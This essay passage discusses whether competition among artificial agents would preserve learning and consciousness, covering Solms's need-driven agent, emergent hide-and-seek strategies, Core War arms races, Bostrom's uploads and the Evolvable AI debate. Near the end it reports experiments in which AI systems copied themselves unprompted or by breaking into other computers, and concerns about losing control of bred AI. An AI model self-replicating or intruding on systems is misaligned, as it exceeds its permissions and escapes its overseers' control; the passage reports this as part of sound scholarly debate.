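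*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* recommends treating each indicator as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness. If someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, then finds that it has a property three times as common in conscious systems as in others, their estimate should rise to 25 per cent. But engineers may include a workspace or a flexible memory because it improves performance. If they would do so equally often in conscious and unconscious machines, finding the property should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. A feature that is good evidence of consciousness in an animal can therefore be poor evidence in a machine.

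### An agent with three needs

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler machine, based on Solms's theory of felt need. The program "survives" in a simulated world by using resources to meet three separate needs. It estimates how well it is doing from limited signals, since it cannot observe its simulated body or surroundings directly, and it prioritizes one need at a time.

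They wanted experts to agree in advance on a test for whether such an agent has feelings. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, whose invited participants included Birch, Jablonka, Humphrey and Merker, hedonic place preference came out ahead in an informal poll. An animal passes this test if it keeps returning to a place where it received something pleasant that meets no bodily need. Zebrafish, for example, keep returning to places where they received drugs, possibly because they like how the drugs feel.

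Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass too, but they do not report running the test. Suppose a blue light has always appeared where there is food. If experimenters then put a blue light somewhere with no food, the agent would infer that it could satisfy its hunger there. It would give hunger priority, go to the light, and keep returning until its unmet need became strong enough to override the misleading signal.

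They think that whether an agent feels anything depends on how it produces its behaviour, so passing the test would not be enough to establish feeling. They identify feeling with the agent's changing confidence that it is meeting its needs, and think an agent with this mechanism may plausibly feel something. They add that passing is not necessary either, because the agent should also feel something if it is merely pushed away from a state it prefers and has to estimate its condition.

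The program is deterministic, so it runs the same way each time. This alone is a weak objection, because human brains may be deterministic too. Solms and colleagues reply that the agent still faces uncertainty, since it has to act on estimates that may be wrong. The program's simplicity is a more serious problem. Many devices estimate hidden quantities from poor signals, such as a phone working out its position from weak satellite reception, and adding three needs and a way of ranking them does not obviously add experience.

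Solms and colleagues contrast their agent with a "zombie" that has no felt uncertainty and would leave as soon as it detected that there was no food. They admit that a zombie with a faulty sensor could pass the test, but say it would soon run out of fuel. But an unfeeling machine could have a quick sensor that the light fools and a slow, accurate one that measures its remaining fuel. It would return to the light for a while and then look elsewhere, as they predict their agent would.

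If the prediction is correct, it therefore weakens the behavioural test more than it supports the claim that the agent feels anything. Related tests on animals have the same weakness. A program built to avoid damage could presumably pass a version of Crook's octopus experiment. It would prefer the chamber where its damage signal had fallen, and only if it had been damaged. The octopus's behaviour is still better evidence of feeling than the program's would be, because octopuses, like people, evolved nervous systems that respond to injury, and nobody built them to pass the test.

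## Whether competition would make artificial agents keep these capacities

Ginsburg and Jablonka think that learning animals in the Cambrian forced one another to keep adapting. Artificial agents can do this too. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another by adapting.

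They illustrate it with a one-player game where the player tries to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. The best plan is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. An agent on its own need only become clever enough for its surroundings, but a competitor that is also learning keeps making the task harder.

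### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues produced a long arms race of this kind at OpenAI. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point whenever all were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

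| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the space and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
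| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the race to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it.

All the agents ran on copies of one network, whose weights changed over hundreds of millions of games. A single game lasted only 240 time steps. During a game, an agent could store where it had seen a box, but its ability to build a shelter was already in its weights when the game began. The six phases are therefore more like the evolution of inborn skills than like learning within an animal's life.

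There is some evidence that competition also improved the agents' memory. In one later test, an agent had to lock four boxes in an order it could discover only by trying. After further training, agents that had first trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better at this than agents that had not. They also did slightly better on only two of the other four tests. The benefit is small for so many games, and these results are far from showing the full set of abilities in UAL.

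### Obstacle courses and fighting programs

New challenges can also come from the surroundings. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and Clune, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. What a walker learns on one course can help it with a harder one later. Walkers trained directly on many of these courses failed to cross them, as did walkers trained on a series of courses leading straight to them. Training on varied challenges can therefore produce skills that direct training does not. But the walkers, like the hiders, acquired these skills in training.

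More recent arms races use language models. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits Aaron Dharna and colleagues with first using such models, in 2025, to write agents that compete with one another. Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and modified programs, and the experimenters kept the versions that did best. In each round, a new program had to beat the winners of all previous rounds.

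Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent were specialists. On average, each could beat or draw with only about 28 per cent of 294 human-written programs. Programs from longer arms races did better against opponents they had never met, and one of the best beat or drew with about 85 per cent. Separate races also tended to produce programs that behaved alike, although their code did not become more alike.

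This counts somewhat against the idea that competition favours learning. The successful programs could react to what they found in memory, but they kept no information from one battle to the next. The language model did not learn either, since its weights stayed fixed and it did not see the results of the battles. Selection through competition, rather than learning, produced a fixed strategy that worked against many opponents.

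### Why artificial arms races stall

An arms race can run in cycles. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, players who keep adapting to one another will return to strategies they have abandoned. Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting has a similar effect, because an agent that no longer knows how to beat an old strategy gives that strategy a chance to return. Training against old opponents helps prevent this. In Core War, programs that had to beat the previous ten winners formed 77 per cent fewer cycles than programs that had to beat only the latest one.

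However, remembering every opponent reduces the pressure to change as the list grows, because each new winner makes less difference to what the next program has to do. An arms race can also run out of possibilities. Baker and colleagues doubted that their agents would get beyond the sixth phase without a richer simulator. *Enhanced POET* (2020) contrasts such systems with nature, where trees created opportunities for giraffes and caterpillars, and new forms have kept appearing for billions of years.

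Removing the designers' goals does not guarantee endless novelty. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes small neural networks that spread over a grid by copying themselves, with no goal to reach. In one long run, a limited budget kept cells dying, and many lineages persisted. In another, without that limit, the networks filled the grid. Few cells then died, which left little room for new networks, and the population settled into stable colonies.

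Competitors in hide-and-seek also had less to lose than Cambrian animals did. A hider that was seen lost a point but was not eaten, and it did not have to find food or reproduce. It could not evolve a better eye or a harder shell, because the simulator fixed its body and senses.

Older simulations of artificial life come closer. In Tierra, from the early 1990s, programs copied themselves and competed for processor time. Some became parasites that lacked their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Like the barnacle *Sacculina*, which benefits from its host's brain, they did well by giving up a complicated ability that their hosts could supply.

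### Learning for oneself or copying the answer

Competition gives agents some reasons to keep learning after deployment. An opponent that can study a fixed agent may find a trick that works every time, and the trick will work on every copy of that agent. Designers also cannot train an agent for situations that nobody foresees. A household robot might have to learn that one particular child hides her shoes in the oven.

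But learning takes time and computing power, and it can go wrong. Lange and Sprekeler, in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), showed that training can produce agents that do not learn. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) describes the task, in which a network repeatedly chooses between two options. One option always gives zero reward. The other's average reward differs in each "life" and comes from a bell curve centred on −1, and individual rewards vary around that average.

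The uncertain option is worth choosing in only about 2 per cent of lives if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, and in about 31 per cent if the standard deviation is 2. The trained networks explored the uncertain option when lives differed enough and there was time to learn from noisy payoffs. Otherwise they always took the safe option, which was also the best strategy mathematically.

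Machines have an alternative that animals lack, because engineers can copy one agent's weights exactly into another. Suppose a firm has 1,000 robots that all do the same job. A robot earns 10 units a day if it does the job correctly and nothing if it does not, and from time to time the correct method changes to a new one. The firm has three choices:

- **Fixed robots:** engineers retrain a network centrally and copy it to every robot, which takes 20 days after each change.
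- **Robots that all learn:** each robot works out the new method in 2 days, but its ability to learn costs 1 unit every day.
- **One learner:** a single robot learns in 2 days, and the firm immediately copies the result to the other 999.

If the method changes every *T* days, a fixed robot earns an average of 10(*T* − 20)/*T* a day, or nothing if *T* is below 20. A robot that learns for itself earns an average of 10(*T* − 2)/*T* − 1 a day. With one learner, the daily cost of learning is a thousandth of a unit per robot.

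| Method changes every | Fixed robots | All learn | One learner, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 180 days | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 60 days | 6.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 20 days | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 days | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Robots that all learn overtake fixed robots once the method changes as often as every 180 days. They fall behind again when it changes about every two days, because what they learn is immediately out of date. Learning is therefore an advantage at intermediate rates of change, as in Stephens's model for animals. If engineers needed only 5 days to retrain the fixed robots, robots that all learn would not overtake them until the method changed every 30 days, rather than every 180.

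Copying makes a bigger difference than either. If one robot learns and the others copy what it learned, the firm does at least as well as with either alternative at every rate in the table except the fastest, where it loses a negligible amount. Competition between firms would then preserve the capacity to learn in only one robot out of a thousand. This depends on all the robots having the same job. If each works in a different household, or faces an opponent that adapts specifically to it, one robot's lesson may be useless to the others, and each will need to learn for itself.

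### Capacity, architecture and consciousness

Competition could preserve open-ended learning in artificial agents without preserving the kind of architecture that produces it in animals. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that selection for efficiency or robustness can change how a nervous system computes, and that the new architecture then makes new kinds of cognition possible. The same may be true of machines, but an architecture that is efficient for a brain may be inefficient for a computer. For instance, a computer with enough storage could search a complete record of what it has sensed instead of relying on attention and a shared workspace.

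Some animal-like features might survive for other reasons. A robot with one body can go in only one direction at a time, so it needs a way to choose a single action, as Merker thinks animals do. A program that can run a thousand copies of itself might not need this, because it could try a thousand actions at once.

Even if both the learning and the architecture survived, whether consciousness did too would depend on which theory is correct.

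| Theory | What competition would have to preserve | Would open-ended learning in a machine be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| UAL | The hallmarks of consciousness | Not settled, because the claim covers only living organisms |
| Global workspace | Wide broadcasting of selected information | Only if the learning depends on it |
| Solms's felt need | Ranking separate needs under uncertainty | No, but a machine that also did this might feel something |
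| Attention schema | A model of the machine's own attention | No, but a machine with this model might believe it was conscious |
| Humphrey's theory | Felt sensations that support a sense of self | No, because he thinks learning can be clever but unfelt |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Life | No, unless the machine was also alive |

Inferring an architecture from a capacity for learning is easiest to defend for animals, because brains have limits that computers lack. Inferring consciousness from that architecture requires some form of functionalism. Birch and colleagues rely on neither inference for machines. The argument that competition will keep machines conscious because it keeps them learning has to combine claims from conflicting theories.

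### Minds without experience

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite possibility, that competition would eliminate consciousness. He imagines that people copy their minds into computers and that these "uploads" can then multiply almost instantly. Later, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules. An upload can hire one module for arithmetic, another for language and a third to make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody feels anything.

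In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work, because those who stop to play or fall in love cannot compete. He does not predict either outcome. He accepts that the most efficient combination of modules might be about as complex as a human mind, since the modules may need to fit one another closely.

He also considers whether play, or consciousness itself, might survive as a costly signal of quality, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, partly because uploads would not need to attract mates and partly because an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Many costly signals, such as destroying one's own property to show wealth, also have no value in themselves.

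A more basic objection is that experience may be inseparable from something useful. If being in pain is, for instance, being in any state that lets an agent as a whole learn from damage, competition cannot remove pain and keep that kind of learning. If pain is instead a particular kind of neural activity, a replaceable cause of learning, or a by-product, a competitor might learn just as well without it. Engineers can deliberately search for a substitute that evolution might never have found.

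Outsourcing makes the objection less convincing even for someone who defines pain by the role it plays. If one firm's module registers the damage, another's stores the lesson and a third's chooses what to do, no module fills the whole role. The network of modules might fill it, but Bostrom notes that people generally assume corporations have no experience beyond that of the people in them. His scenario requires only that dividing up the work be more efficient than keeping it in one mind, so consciousness need not be a disadvantage in itself.

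Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing. He argues that a single state could not do this for long without falling behind its rivals, so the remedy would require some form of global coordination.

### Selection among AI systems

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist, helped develop the idea of unlimited heredity, on which Ginsburg and Jablonka modelled their marker, unlimited associative learning.

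According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, AI systems could pass on what they had learned, which animals cannot do genetically. This would make learning more valuable to a lineage but reduce later generations' need to repeat it. The biologists also warn that breeding AI systems for greater cognitive ability may make them harder to control, whereas breeding has mostly made farm animals more manageable.

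The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that current AI systems are domesticated. The Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that truly Darwinian evolution of AI is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, even when the systems design their own successors.

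In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that breeders can test only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

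For now, Boudry's description seems more accurate, since people still decide which models to train and run. While that is so, open-ended learning will survive if customers pay for it. Developers cannot select directly for consciousness, because they have no test for it. They could select for machines that talk convincingly about their feelings, or for machines that never mention them, but either choice might have no effect on whether the machines feel anything.

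An ecosystem of self-copying programs would be more like the Cambrian, because the programs would have to obtain resources and reproduce. But it would not necessarily favour intelligent programs. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler. A self-copying program might likewise exploit more intelligent systems without learning anything itself.

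Programs and people might also come to depend on each other. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two kinds of microbe did when they formed the first complex cells. One of them became the mitochondrion, which has since lost most of its genes. Humans or AI might likewise lose abilities that the other supplied, including the ability to learn.

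If programs without UAL evolved it over many generations without anyone designing it, Birch and colleagues could no longer attribute it simply to conscious designers. They would have to decide whether the programs counted as living organisms. If so, the theory would imply that the programs were conscious. If not, undirected selection would have produced UAL outside living things, and they would need to explain why it required consciousness in animals.
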